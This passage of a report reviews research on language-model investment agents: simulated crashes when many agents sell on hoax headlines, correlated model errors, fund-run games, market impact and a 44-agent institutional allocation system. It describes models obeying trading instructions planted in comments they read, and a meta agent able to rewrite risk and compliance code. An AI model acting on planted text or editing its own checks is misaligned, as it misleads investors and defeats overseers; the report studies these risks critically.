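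Several results bear on the choice, though none applies both methods to the same model's views. *PortBench* comes closest. It kept the models' choice of assets and the share they gave each class, but replaced their weights within each class with ones from a simple formula. Estimated risk fell in 82% of cases, but the test doesn't show that returns would have held up.

*OpenPM* gives some contrary evidence. Cai and colleagues included a formula that kept the stocks with positive analyst scores and gave more weight to the less volatile ones. With either set of analyst scores, it earned less than 1%, which was less than most of the language models and far less than equal weights. Its drawdowns were under 6%, compared with 8–9% for equal weights. This evidence is limited because the formula ignores correlations, so it isn't a full optimiser, and because all the portfolios started on the same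 day.

TradeArena also compared language models with nine conventional strategies in eight scenarios, two with real prices and six with simulated ones. The best model beat the best conventional strategy in only one scenario. In the real 2022 downturn, a portfolio that balanced each asset's contribution to risk gained 4.8%, while the best model gained 2.6%. The winning strategy varied across scenarios, so an investor could not have known in advance which one to use.

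On balance, the evidence favours leaving the weights to a formula, mainly because a formula controls risk better. The case on returns is much weaker, and equal weights are hard for either method to beat. A model should probably set the weights itself only when the owner has needs that the formula can't represent, which are rarer than they seem. The owner who needs $20,000 for a house in the spring could have the model turn her letter into a rule that at least 20% of her $100,000 stays in cash until then. She can check that number herself, and the optimiser can divide the rest of the money.

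## What happens when false news or a sudden fall reaches many agents?

Even a well-diversified portfolio is exposed to what other investors do. If thousands of people use agents that use similar models to process the same news, many of those agents may sell at the same moment, and their owners will get much worse prices than they would in a test on past prices.

Wang and Saxena measured how three models reacted to bad news about a stock, then let hundreds of agents with the same reactions trade in a simulated market.

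### One headline, four hoaxes

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil and had to reply with an order to buy, sell or hold. The share price had moved between −6% and +6% in the previous five minutes, and the position was either new or down 3%. Half the prompts also contained an unsourced report that the American securities regulator was investigating the company's accounts.

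DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the report, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. The orders covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. The report had no source, and the models could have waited or sold only part of the position, though selling is a defensible response to a real investigation.

A second test replaced the investigation with a lowered earnings forecast or the chief executive's resignation. It also used a prompt that imitated a team of analysts with a risk manager. For every combination of headline and prompt, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. Without a headline, the team prompt led to sales in only four or five of 27 cases, so the news caused most of the selling.

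When the prompt contained no headline, the three models behaved very differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was already losing money.

Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. The oldest, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex, erased $2.2 billion of the company's market value in 16 minutes. The table shows how often each model sold.

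| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, 2013 (one name changed) | at most 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | at most 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held in 318 of its 324 decisions on the Associated Press and Pentagon hoaxes, and in 307 of those replies it wrote that the item needed confirmation. But it sold every time it read the Emulex release, so its caution doesn't extend to every kind of document.

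The original 2013 tweet named Barack Obama, but the table's version refers to "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and 98 of its 116 other replies identified the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. With the name changed, it sold in 96%. Gemini apparently recognised a famous event from its training text rather than judging whether the claim was plausible. The same kind of memory distorts backtests, and here it would make a model look much safer in a test on old hoaxes than it would be with a new one.

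### A market with 400 agents

The simulated market trades one stock for an hour, second by second. The stock's fundamental value stays at $100. Value traders buy below that price and sell above it, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. Each agent starts with 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, the delay that Wang and Saxena measured for TradingAgents. The agents' decisions are staggered across that interval. The agents buy and sell as often as the real models did in the first step, and each sale is a single order for the agent's whole position.

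If others keep selling at a steady rate of s shares a second, the price stops falling once the value traders buy just as fast. This happens when

fall in dollars = s / 80

The simulation has three shocks, each starting after ten minutes:

- The false headline about an investigation reaches about 93% of the agents. In a market without agents, it lowers the price by only 0.1%.
- A large investor sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated price falls 2.6%.
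- A larger sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, or 733 a second, imitates the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the American market fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. The formula gives $9.17, and the simulated price falls 9.2%.

Wang and Saxena count any fall to at least 5% below the fundamental value as a crash. The false headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. The results for Luna and Gemini were similar.

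With 400 agents, the price fell by an average of 9.6% at its lowest point. Those agents own 120,000 shares. The large investor sells the same number in the second shock, but the price falls by only 2.6%. The agents' sales lower the price more because they take place within one four-minute cycle. If their orders were evenly spaced, the agents would sell about 467 shares a second, and the formula gives a fall of $5.83. The rest of the fall probably comes from bunching, because several orders of 300 shares may arrive almost together, and an order can move the price up to five times as much in a volatile market as in a calm one.

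In such runs the price recovers within minutes, but by then the agents have sold 63% of their owners' shares at prices at least 5% below the fundamental value. With 400 agents, the owners lost 5.2% of their holdings compared with doing nothing.

The second and third shocks involve no false news, so only agents that sell on falling prices make them worse. Luna agents had no effect on either shock. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the second shock became a crash in 94% of runs. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the third shock deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%, while with 400 Gemini agents it reached 10.8%.

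Faster agents make the fall worse. The price fell 24.6% when the DeepSeek agents decided every 120 seconds and 35.9% when they decided every 60 seconds. Faster agents put more shares on the market before the value traders have time to buy.

Some of these figures are uncertain because the agents' behaviour in each market state is based on nine answers from a model. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the 17.3% fall stayed fairly stable, ranging from 15.8% to 18.1%. But the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the second shock into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%, so that result is unreliable.

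### Corroboration, halts, limits and pauses

Wang and Saxena then gave every agent the same controls, one at a time. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False headline | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market without agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Source corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
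| Rule-based halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Source corroboration requires a second source to confirm a headline before an agent acts on it. This completely blocks the false headline in the simulation, where no second source exists, but has no effect on the other two shocks, where the agents react to prices. If a second outlet copies the first and half of the 400 agents accept the story, the market still crashes in 88% of runs. Checking that a source is well known wouldn't be enough either. The four historical hoaxes came through a press-release service, a hacked news account and fake verified accounts, and would probably all have passed that check.

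The rule-based halt freezes an agent's new orders for ten minutes after the price falls unusually sharply within a minute. The fall must exceed three times the standard deviation of one-minute price changes in a calm market. No language model is involved in triggering the halt, so it can stop orders from agents whose models have already decided to sell. The halt removes nearly all of the agents' effect in all three shocks.

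The halt has a drawback, because agents' ordinary trading can also trigger it. In an hour without any shock, it stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations lowered these figures to 0.2 and 1.5, but made the falls during shocks slightly deeper.

The hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. They work well when agents react to falling prices, since many agents already have losses by then. They work less well against the headline because the first agents sell before they have lost anything, and 6% of the headline runs still crashed.

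The last row of the table shows the pause that American exchanges already apply to large stocks. The price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and if it stays at that boundary for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The false headline never triggered this pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. Because the agents' orders arrive over four minutes, the average falls with the price, which lowers the boundary too. In the third shock, the exchange paused trading twice per run, but the DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

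### Why stopping works better than selling

Many investors instead use a stop-loss, which sells the position. Xia and colleagues had warned that similar agents might trigger their stop-losses together. When Wang and Saxena replaced the hard limits with stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, the stock lost more than half its price in 400 of 450 shocks.

Each forced sale lowers the price for everyone else. In a calm version of this market, selling 300 shares lowers the price by $0.12, and in a volatile one by up to $0.60. If many agents will sell at about $97, the first few sales push the price below the next agents' thresholds, and their sales push it lower still. Within seconds there are far more shares for sale than the value traders can buy. An agent that stops trading keeps its shares, so its loss doesn't cause losses for others.

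The rule-based halt didn't prevent the collapses, because stop-loss orders bypass it. With the halt switched on, the third shock still ended in a collapse in all 150 runs.

A stop-loss may still protect one investor from a fall that continues, and her order hardly affects the price. The danger comes when many investors set similar thresholds for the same stock. Real thresholds are probably more varied than the simulated ones, because investors buy at different prices and choose different percentages.

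Stopping also looks good partly because the simulated price always returns to $100, so an investor who stays invested recovers the whole loss. To check this, Wang and Saxena ran a version in which the news was true and the fundamental value fell by 8%. Without controls, panic selling by 400 agents pushed the price a further 9.6–11.1% below the new value, and their owners finished 4.2–5.9 percentage points behind investors who had held on. With the halt and the hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

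Neither version covers an investor who has borrowed and may have to sell whatever the limits say.

### How closely the simulation resembles a real market

The agents in the main experiment are unrealistically alike. They all follow one model's decisions, hold equal positions and decide at equal intervals. Wang and Saxena relaxed these assumptions one at a time, again using DeepSeek's decisions except when they mixed models.

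| Setting | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Larger sale, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Decision cycles from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five kinds of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 8.6% |

Mixing the models hardly reduced the headline crashes, because all three sell on that headline. It helped more in the third shock, where Luna agents don't react to falling prices. Telling the agents that they worked for different kinds of investor, such as a retiree or a day trader, raised the number of agents needed for a crash. But it also made some agents follow trends, so even Luna agents deepened the third shock to 12.7%.

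Varying the decision cycles helped most because the orders no longer arrived together, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

The agents' decisions came from a table of earlier answers, so Wang and Saxena also ran a version in which Luna made each decision live during the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five runs with 400, as it had with the table.

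Real agents may not control enough money to cause a crash. The simulated stock is thinly traded, and in a market five times deeper it takes about 1,500 agents to make a crash nearly certain. Wang and Saxena point out that this is only about 1% of the more than 150,000 agentic accounts Robinhood had reported by September 2026. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one stock, whereas Robinhood's agentic accounts held roughly $250 million in October, or about $1,700 each. It would take about 27,000 average accounts, all invested entirely in the same stock, to sell as much as those 1,500 agents.

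In the original thin market, 300 agents are enough, equivalent to about 5,400 average accounts. A small company that suddenly became popular could plausibly attract that many agents. This is less likely because the models tend to pick large, heavily covered companies such as Nvidia, whose markets are far deeper. The risk to a broad share fund is smaller still at present, although hoaxes about the White House or the Pentagon affect the whole market.

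The simulation also leaves out people and ordinary trading programs, which might buy during a fall or withdraw, as some did in 2010. Xia and colleagues advise treating such simulations as a source of hypotheses. The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on the chosen market depth, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The mechanism is more credible because it persisted under nearly every change Wang and Saxena made.

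### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

Agents can make the same mistakes without coordinating or seeing one another's orders. The formula for the effective number of holdings in a portfolio also works for forecasters, with ρ now standing for the average correlation between their errors. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten agents running on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to quiz questions. The ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Solving the formula for ρ shows how similar their errors were:

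10 / (1 + 9ρ) = 1.4, so ρ ≈ 0.68

Adding more agents barely helps, since the effective number of agents cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5. Begin and colleagues confirmed this with groups of up to 40 agents, whose accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, no better than the 70% of a single agent.

Correlated errors also matter within a single trading system. Four analyst agents that run on one model, with an error correlation of 0.68, are worth only about 1.3 independent analysts. Suppose ten copies of a model score the outlook for bonds, each with a typical error of 0.4. Their average would have an error of about 0.13 if the errors were independent, but about 0.34 with the same correlation of 0.68. If most of the copies miss the same "not" in a central bank statement, their agreement will look like independent confirmation of the wrong reading.

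Using different models helps somewhat. Across four families of small models, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. At 0.40, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving the copies different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a training stage in which a model learns to favour answers that people or other models rate highly. In one family of 70-billion-parameter models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so a developer who left it out to reduce the similarity would lose accuracy.

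The figure of 1.4 doesn't apply directly to trading. The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which models trained on similar text are especially likely to share. People also tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so some of the correlation comes from the difficulty of the questions rather than how a model works.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that was a sensible response to the gap between price and value. Averaging what remained across any number of models could remove only about half the variance. This implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging even an unlimited number of them would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

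More capable models behaved more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds generally, a regulator or an investor can't assume that agents from competing providers will behave differently. But the statistics overstate the strength of the evidence, because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models and so aren't independent observations.

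Investment firms may also depend on the same model without knowing it. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) studies manager agents from four model families, all of which delegate their research to helpers that run on the same few models. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 60% of the helpers' recorded turns. An outsider who counted only the managers' models would miss this shared dependence.

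Shared information can make different models fail together as well. Of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena examined, 14 used news as an input. Ross and colleagues tested the effect in a simulated market. With accurate information, the price stayed closer to the fundamental value as more language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders.

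The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures whether models follow instructions in the text they read. *Fin-Bias* (2026) made a subtler change by replacing the rating in an analyst's report with a false one that could contradict the rest of the report. The models' average herding score, which measures how far they followed such ratings, was about 30%. Larger models were not clearly better at resisting them.

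### Identical investors that disagree

So far, similar agents have mostly acted alike, but *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, reports an exception. The researchers studied a run on an investment fund, where investors may rush to redeem (cash in) their shares because they expect others to do so.

In their game, 50 investors hold one share each, and 30 of them can redeem now or stay. An investor who redeems receives 1. To pay out each 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the extra cost. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

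(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if 29 others do. The best choice therefore depends on what the others will do. Below a θ of 0.5, redeeming is always better, and above about 0.77, staying is always better.

Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of artificial investor. The first used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates the value of each action and updates the estimate after every round. These investors coordinated almost perfectly, all redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher.

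The coordination became harmful when the researchers added default risk, so that an investor who stayed received nothing with probability 1 − θ. The average payoff didn't change, but the Q-learning investors now redeemed even when staying was clearly better, because a run of defaults can push their estimate of staying too low. After each round, the new estimate is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payoff. If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying is worth 1.6 on average. Five defaults in a row lower an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming. The investor then starts to redeem, and because it experiments less as training goes on, it may never learn that staying was better.

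The second kind of investor was a language model, DeepSeek R1. All 30 investors received the same prompt, in separate calls and with the temperature set to zero. When θ was below 0.5 or above 0.77, they all made the correct choice. In between, some redeemed and others stayed. In their written reasoning, some expected the others to stay, some expected them to leave, and some assumed that both were equally likely. Default risk made almost no difference, because the model calculated average payoffs and didn't learn from a run of bad luck.

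The investors disagreed less about what others would do when each received only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. They all reasoned that everyone would redeem below some threshold, which in theory is about 0.57 here. With the true value at 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, but the split now came from their different estimates rather than different beliefs about one another.

Fewer investors redeemed when the researchers described the same game without mentioning a fund or money. A small change to a widely used prompt could therefore shift many investors in the same direction.

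### When do agents act alike?

The ECB result casts some doubt on the idea that copies of one model always move together, as do other experiments. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding experiments with language models. The models relied more on private information than people do and less on what others had done, although instructions to maximise profit could make them herd when herding was rational. By contrast, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) put 14 leading models in an experimental asset market and found that they reproduced human investors' behavioural patterns, with measurable effects on market stability. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), markets of language models reached the expected price less reliably than markets of people, and results varied widely between model families.

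Together, these results suggest that copies of a model agree when the information points one way and disagree when the answer depends on guessing what others will do. The headline in Wang and Saxena's test pointed clearly towards selling, and the models sold. In the ECB's fund game, the copies split in a middle range where two opposite choices are both reasonable. Outside that range, where one answer was clearly right, they were as unanimous as the agents that sold on the headline.

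In a market shock, agents are likely to react the same way to an alarming report at first. They may disagree about whether to keep selling after a 5% fall, because that depends more on what others will do. But in the simulated crash, the first reaction is enough, since all the damage from the headline comes from one round of sales. The investors in the fund game also chose only once and never saw a falling price, so their disagreement is little evidence of whether agents would avoid selling during a crash.

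Disagreement among investors can also cause problems. If 15 of the 30 investors leave the fund when θ is 0.55, those who stay receive about 0.98, slightly less than they would have got by leaving. The fund's manager also can't predict how much cash to keep ready, because a small change in wording or information could greatly change how many investors leave.

The headline result therefore deserves more weight for sudden news about a single investment, and the ECB result for slower decisions about leaving a fund. Asset allocation mostly involves slower decisions, but slow agents don't necessarily trade at different times. Daily agents that decide after the close all send their orders at the next open. False news published in the evening could then make many of them sell together at 9:30, without the varied timing that made crashes rarer in the simulation. The overnight wait would at least give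 people and other news outlets time to expose the story, which would help if the agents check again before they trade.

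## What changes when the portfolio belongs to an institution?

A large pension fund can move a price with one order, which would take hundreds of small agents acting together. Institutions also hold assets they can't sell quickly, owe money to other people and have to follow written rules.

### How size uses up an edge

Market impact is the price movement that an investor's own order causes. A buyer who wants more shares than sellers are offering at the current price has to pay more for the rest. On average, the movement follows a simple empirical rule:

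impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Q is the order size, V is the value traded on a normal day, σ is the daily volatility and Y is a constant close to 1. If Y is 1 and a stock has a daily volatility of 2% and $100 million of daily trading, a $10 million order moves the price by 2% × √0.1, or about 63 basis points. A $10,000 order moves it by about 2 basis points, so a small investor pays little beyond the spread. *Feasibility-First Satellite Integration in Robust Portfolio Architectures* (2026) also finds that fixed costs and spreads matter more than impact for small portfolios.

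The average cost is lower than the final price movement because the first part of the order trades before the price has moved much. If the price follows the same square-root rule as the order fills, the average cost is two-thirds of the final movement. The table applies this to a signal with an edge of 20 basis points and leaves out the spread.

| Order | Final price movement | Average cost | Edge after impact | Gain or loss |
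|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2 bp | 1.3 bp | 18.7 bp | $19 |
| $100,000 | 6 bp | 4.2 bp | 15.8 bp | $158 |
| $1 million | 20 bp | 13.3 bp | 6.7 bp | $667 |
| $2.25 million | 30 bp | 20 bp | 0 | $0 |
| $10 million | 63 bp | 42 bp | −22 bp | −$22,000 |

The best order size is $1 million, which earns only $667. A backtest that ignored market impact would show a $10 million order gaining $20,000.

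The evidence for the rule is unusually good. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) examined every trading account in all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. Across 2,299 measurements, impact grew with order size to an average power of 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root. The constant is less certain, averaging 0.84 when measured by stock and 1.50 when measured by trader. That range would put the price movement from the $10 million order between 53 and 95 basis points.

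Trading more slowly does little to reduce an order's price impact. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) write in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* that an order that makes up 0.1% of trading while it is being filled has essentially the same impact as one of equal size that makes up 1%. Researchers still disagree about why. The square-root law typically describes orders of up to about a tenth of daily volume, so the $10 million order is near the limit of what the evidence covers.

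### How much money can a strategy manage?

A strategy's capacity is the amount of money it can manage before trading costs use up its gains. In *Generative AI for Stock Selection*, Rasekhschaffe (2026) had GPT-4.1 write formulas that turn market data into stock signals, which a conventional machine-learning model then combined. With $100 million under management, trading costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 1.57 to 0.78. The strategy was profitable only up to about $500 million, which is small for an institution.

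Strategies that favour smaller companies can manage much less money. In *Alpha-R1* (2025), a language model reads economic news and selects which stock-picking signals to use. In an index of smaller Chinese companies, the strategy's capacity was between 10 million and 100 million yuan, or very roughly $1.4 million to $14 million.

A retail product can reach the same limits if it gives every customer the same advice. *One Basket, Many Experts* (2026) tested an investment recommendation method. Its advantage survived trading costs for small portfolios but disappeared at about €300,000 per user. The limit per user is lower still when all users share one list. If 100,000 customers each invest €3,000 in the same list, they trade like a €300 million fund. The €300,000 figure is a rough guide because the study measured liquidity from one broker's transactions instead of the whole market's.

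A portfolio's size matters less in asset allocation than in picking stocks, because broad funds and government bonds trade in much larger amounts than single stocks. If the invented portfolio were worth $1 billion instead of $100,000, the same decision would mean selling $60 million of shares and buying $70 million of bonds. Assuming each market trades $1 billion a day, with daily volatility of 1% for shares and 0.4% for bonds, the trades' price impact would cost about $147,000, or 1.5 basis points of the portfolio. Four such decisions a year would cost 6 basis points, while one a week would cost 77 basis points a year.

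*Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) also finds modest costs in liquid markets, estimating that trend-following funds lose only about 0.1 of their Sharpe ratio to market impact when they trade about 1% of daily volume. An institution can therefore use a language model to shift money between large, liquid markets a few times a year without losing much to market impact, but it can't simply scale up a strategy that trades small stocks every day.

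### Private assets, pensions and restrictions

Some institutional assets have no daily market. An endowment may own buildings or stakes in private companies that take months to sell, and their recorded values come from occasional appraisals. These values change slowly, so the assets look safer than they are, and an optimiser that uses the recorded volatility without correcting it will buy too much of them.

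Suppose an endowment has $40 million in private assets and $60 million in public ones, and public markets fall by 30%. Private assets now make up 49% of the portfolio. An agent told to rebalance to 40% would have to sell private stakes at a discount, if it could sell them at all. It would be more sensible to tell the agent to let the share drift and use new money to bring it back to 40%.

A pension fund also has to consider what it owes. A fund might have $1 billion of assets, including $400 million of bonds, and pension promises worth $1 billion today. For each percentage point that interest rates fall, the value of the promises rises by about 15%, because the fund will earn less on the money it sets aside, while the bonds gain only 6%. If rates fall by half a point and nothing else changes, the assets gain $12 million and the promises grow by $75 million, leaving the fund $63 million short.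 An agent that scores itself on the portfolio's return would record a gain. It might also move money from bonds into cash to lower volatility, which would increase the fund's risk of a shortfall.

Clients add their own restrictions, such as a ban on tobacco companies or on firms with "significant" weapons sales. A model can read such a restriction, but it may interpret "significant" differently from one run to the next. The institution can avoid this by having a person turn the restriction into a list of forbidden securities that ordinary code checks before each trade.

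Trustees manage money for beneficiaries who usually can't choose another manager, and trustees must be able to explain their decisions to those beneficiaries. A private investor can accept an agent's choice because she likes it, but trustees need reasons they have examined themselves.

### A committee of 44 agents

The most detailed proposal for using language models in this setting is the system that Ang and colleagues describe. All three hold senior positions at Altbridge, a New York firm that two of them run, so they have a stake in the idea. They argue that human attention is what limits institutions most. An investment committee meets for a few hours each month or quarter, and its staff often have time to try only one method of building a portfolio.

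The system sets the strategic asset allocation, the long-term target share of each asset class. People write the investment policy statement, which sets the institution's objectives, permitted assets and risk limits, and agents do the rest of the analysis.

| Agent | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | 1 | Judges the state of the economy |
| Asset class | 18 | Estimate return and volatility for one class each |
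| Covariance | 1 | Estimates how the classes move together |
| Portfolio construction | 21 | Propose one portfolio each |
| Chief risk officer | 1 | Reports on the risks of every proposal |
| Chief investment officer (CIO) | 1 | Chooses the final portfolio |
| Meta agent | 1 | Revises the other agents |

The macro agent scores growth, inflation, monetary policy and financial conditions, then classifies the economy as in expansion, late in the cycle, in recession or in recovery. All the asset-class agents receive this classification. For shares, each agent calculates expected returns with six methods, some based on past returns and others on current valuations. A language model then chooses one of the results or blends them. Its estimate has to lie between the lowest and highest results, but this range can be wide. For American growth shares, it was 3.2% to 13.3% a year in the March 2026 run.

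The language models call ordinary programs for the statistics and the optimisation, which avoids many of the calculation errors a model might make alone. Nineteen of the construction agents use established methods, from equal weights to standard optimisers. Another searches the literature for a method the system lacks. The last, the adversarial diversifier, builds a portfolio as different as possible from the average of the others while keeping its estimated Sharpe ratio above a minimum.

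Next, each construction agent reviews two other proposals, one from its own family of methods and one from another, which produces 42 reviews. After reading all the reviews, each agent awards five points down to one to its top five proposals, excluding its own, and deducts two points from the one it ranks worst. The system combines these votes with numerical scores to shortlist five proposals, which their agents then revise.

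The CIO agent receives all 21 portfolios along with the reviews, votes and risk reports. It can select one portfolio or combine portfolios in one of seven ways. It then writes a memo for the institution's committee giving its recommendation, the reasons for it, the main risks and the dissenting views. The committee can question the memo and approve or reject the portfolio.

### What the vote changed

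Ang and colleagues ran the system in March 2026 on 18 liquid asset classes that investors can buy through exchange-traded funds. The run excludes private assets, and the example policy statement includes no pension promises, so it leaves out two of the hardest problems institutions face.

The macro agent classified the economy as late in the business cycle, with a risk of high inflation and weak growth. In the vote, a method called maximum diversification received 96 of a possible 100 points from 20 other agents, so at least 16 of them must have ranked it first.

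This near-unanimous vote hardly affected the final portfolio. The CIO agent combined all 21 portfolios and gave more weight to those closest to the average. Maximum diversification received 3.1% of the weight, while market-value weighting, ranked nineteenth, received 11.1%. The five highest-ranked methods together received 22.1%, slightly less than the 23.8% they would have received if all methods had counted equally. A committee member who read about the vote could easily overestimate its effect on the portfolio.

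The final portfolio had 44.9% in shares, 41.7% in bonds, 8.1% in cash and the rest in property funds, gold and commodities. Shares accounted for about 83% of its estimated risk.

### Two missed targets

The example policy statement has four numerical targets. The return in the table is the expected 6.87% minus inflation of between 2.4% and 3%.

| Measure | Target | March 2026 portfolio |
|---|---|---|
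| Return above inflation | 3–4% a year | 3.9–4.5% |
| Expected volatility | 8–12% | 7.54% |
| Largest drawdown | at most 25% | 25.6% |
| Tracking error | at most 6% | 2.41% |

Tracking error measures how far the portfolio's returns are likely to differ from those of a benchmark, which here is 60% shares and 40% bonds. The drawdown comes from a simulation that holds the final weights fixed from 1996 to 2026.

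The portfolio missed two targets because its volatility was too low and its drawdown too deep. Ang and colleagues defend this by noting that both targets were soft limits, which the agents may miss if they explain why, rather than hard limits, which a portfolio must satisfy.

This defence is reasonable for volatility. Even with 30 years of monthly returns, an estimate of 7.5% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a shortfall of 0.46 points may be partly noise. The expected return also met its target, and few trustees would want the system to take more risk just to reach 8%.

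The drawdown is harder to excuse. It would have exceeded the limit by only 0.6 points, but the simulation covers a single historical period, and the portfolio has no margin if the next crash is worse.

The comparison with the benchmark doesn't help much either. The 60/40 benchmark had a simulated drawdown of 34.3%. A mix of about 75% in the benchmark and 25% in cash would have reduced that to roughly 25.6% and held 45% in shares, almost the same as the agents' portfolio. The agents' portfolio had a simulated Sharpe ratio of 0.39, against 0.41 for the benchmark. Ang and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller drawdown comes mechanically from taking less risk, and stress that a single run is not a backtest.

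With this mix of assets, no amount of cash would satisfy both targets. Holding less cash would raise volatility to 8% but deepen the drawdown to about 27%, while holding enough to reduce the drawdown to 25% would push volatility further below its band. The agents would have needed a different mix, or the trustees would have needed to decide which target mattered more.

That decision belongs to the trustees because it concerns the fund's purpose. If both limits had been hard, the system would have had to find another asset mix or report that it couldn't meet them, and the committee would have learned of the conflict before seeing a recommendation. With soft limits, the CIO agent makes the decision, and the committee receives a finished portfolio with an explanation. Requiring that explanation does little to restrain the agent, because language models easily produce plausible ones.

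The paper is also inconsistent about how binding the policy statement is. It describes compliance as "non-negotiable" for the CIO agent, yet compliance makes up only 15% of the agent's score for each method. Past Sharpe ratio makes up 25%, so a method with good simulated returns could outscore one that follows the policy more closely.

An institution could fix much of this by marking each limit in its policy statement as hard or soft before the first run. For each soft limit, it could also state how large a miss is acceptable and who must approve it. For example, it might accept a miss of one percentage point on a volatility band but send any breach of the drawdown limit to the committee.

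Hard limits work best on quantities that nobody has to forecast. Code can check exactly whether shares make up more than 50% of a portfolio. A limit on expected volatility depends on the covariance agent's estimate, so a portfolio can pass the check only because the estimate is too low.

### An agent that rewrites the others

The meta agent is meant to help the system learn. After each rebalancing, it compares past forecasts with actual returns over the previous three years, looks for repeated errors and tests improvements. It can then rewrite the other agents' prompts and Python code, and logs every change with the supporting evidence. For example, if a method keeps overestimating returns late in the economic cycle, the meta agent might give that method less weight.

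The difficulty is that returns are a very noisy guide to whether a long-term forecast was good. If a share fund has a volatility of 16%, its average annual return over three years has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. In March, the agent for American growth shares lowered its blended estimate by 2 points, from 8.2% to 6.2%. To distinguish a 2-point error from chance at two standard errors would take

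(2 × 16 / 2)² = 256 years

Comparing 18 asset classes at once helps less than it seems to, because many of them rise and fall together. The meta agent will therefore often be responding to luck. If expensive shares do well for three years, it may treat the valuation methods as too pessimistic and weaken them shortly before prices fall. Ang and colleagues accept that finding out whether its changes improve performance will take some time. Each change, like a new model version, also makes the system's earlier record a less reliable guide to future performance.

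They propose two safeguards. The meta agent can't edit the policy statement's files, and changes beyond a certain threshold need approval. These are sensible but not sufficient, because an agent that can edit the code that estimates volatility can change whether a portfolio complies without touching the policy statement. The institution should also lock the code that measures risk and checks compliance.

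The threshold's usefulness depends on what it measures. Changing a few words can alter many decisions, as in the European Central Bank's fund experiment, where fewer artificial investors withdrew when the description did not mention money. It would be better to run the old and new versions on the same past inputs and compare the portfolios. The institution should also add up the changes since the last approved version. If a change needs approval only when it moves an asset's weight by more than one percentage point, four unapproved changes of 0.9 points in a year could move it by 3.6 points.

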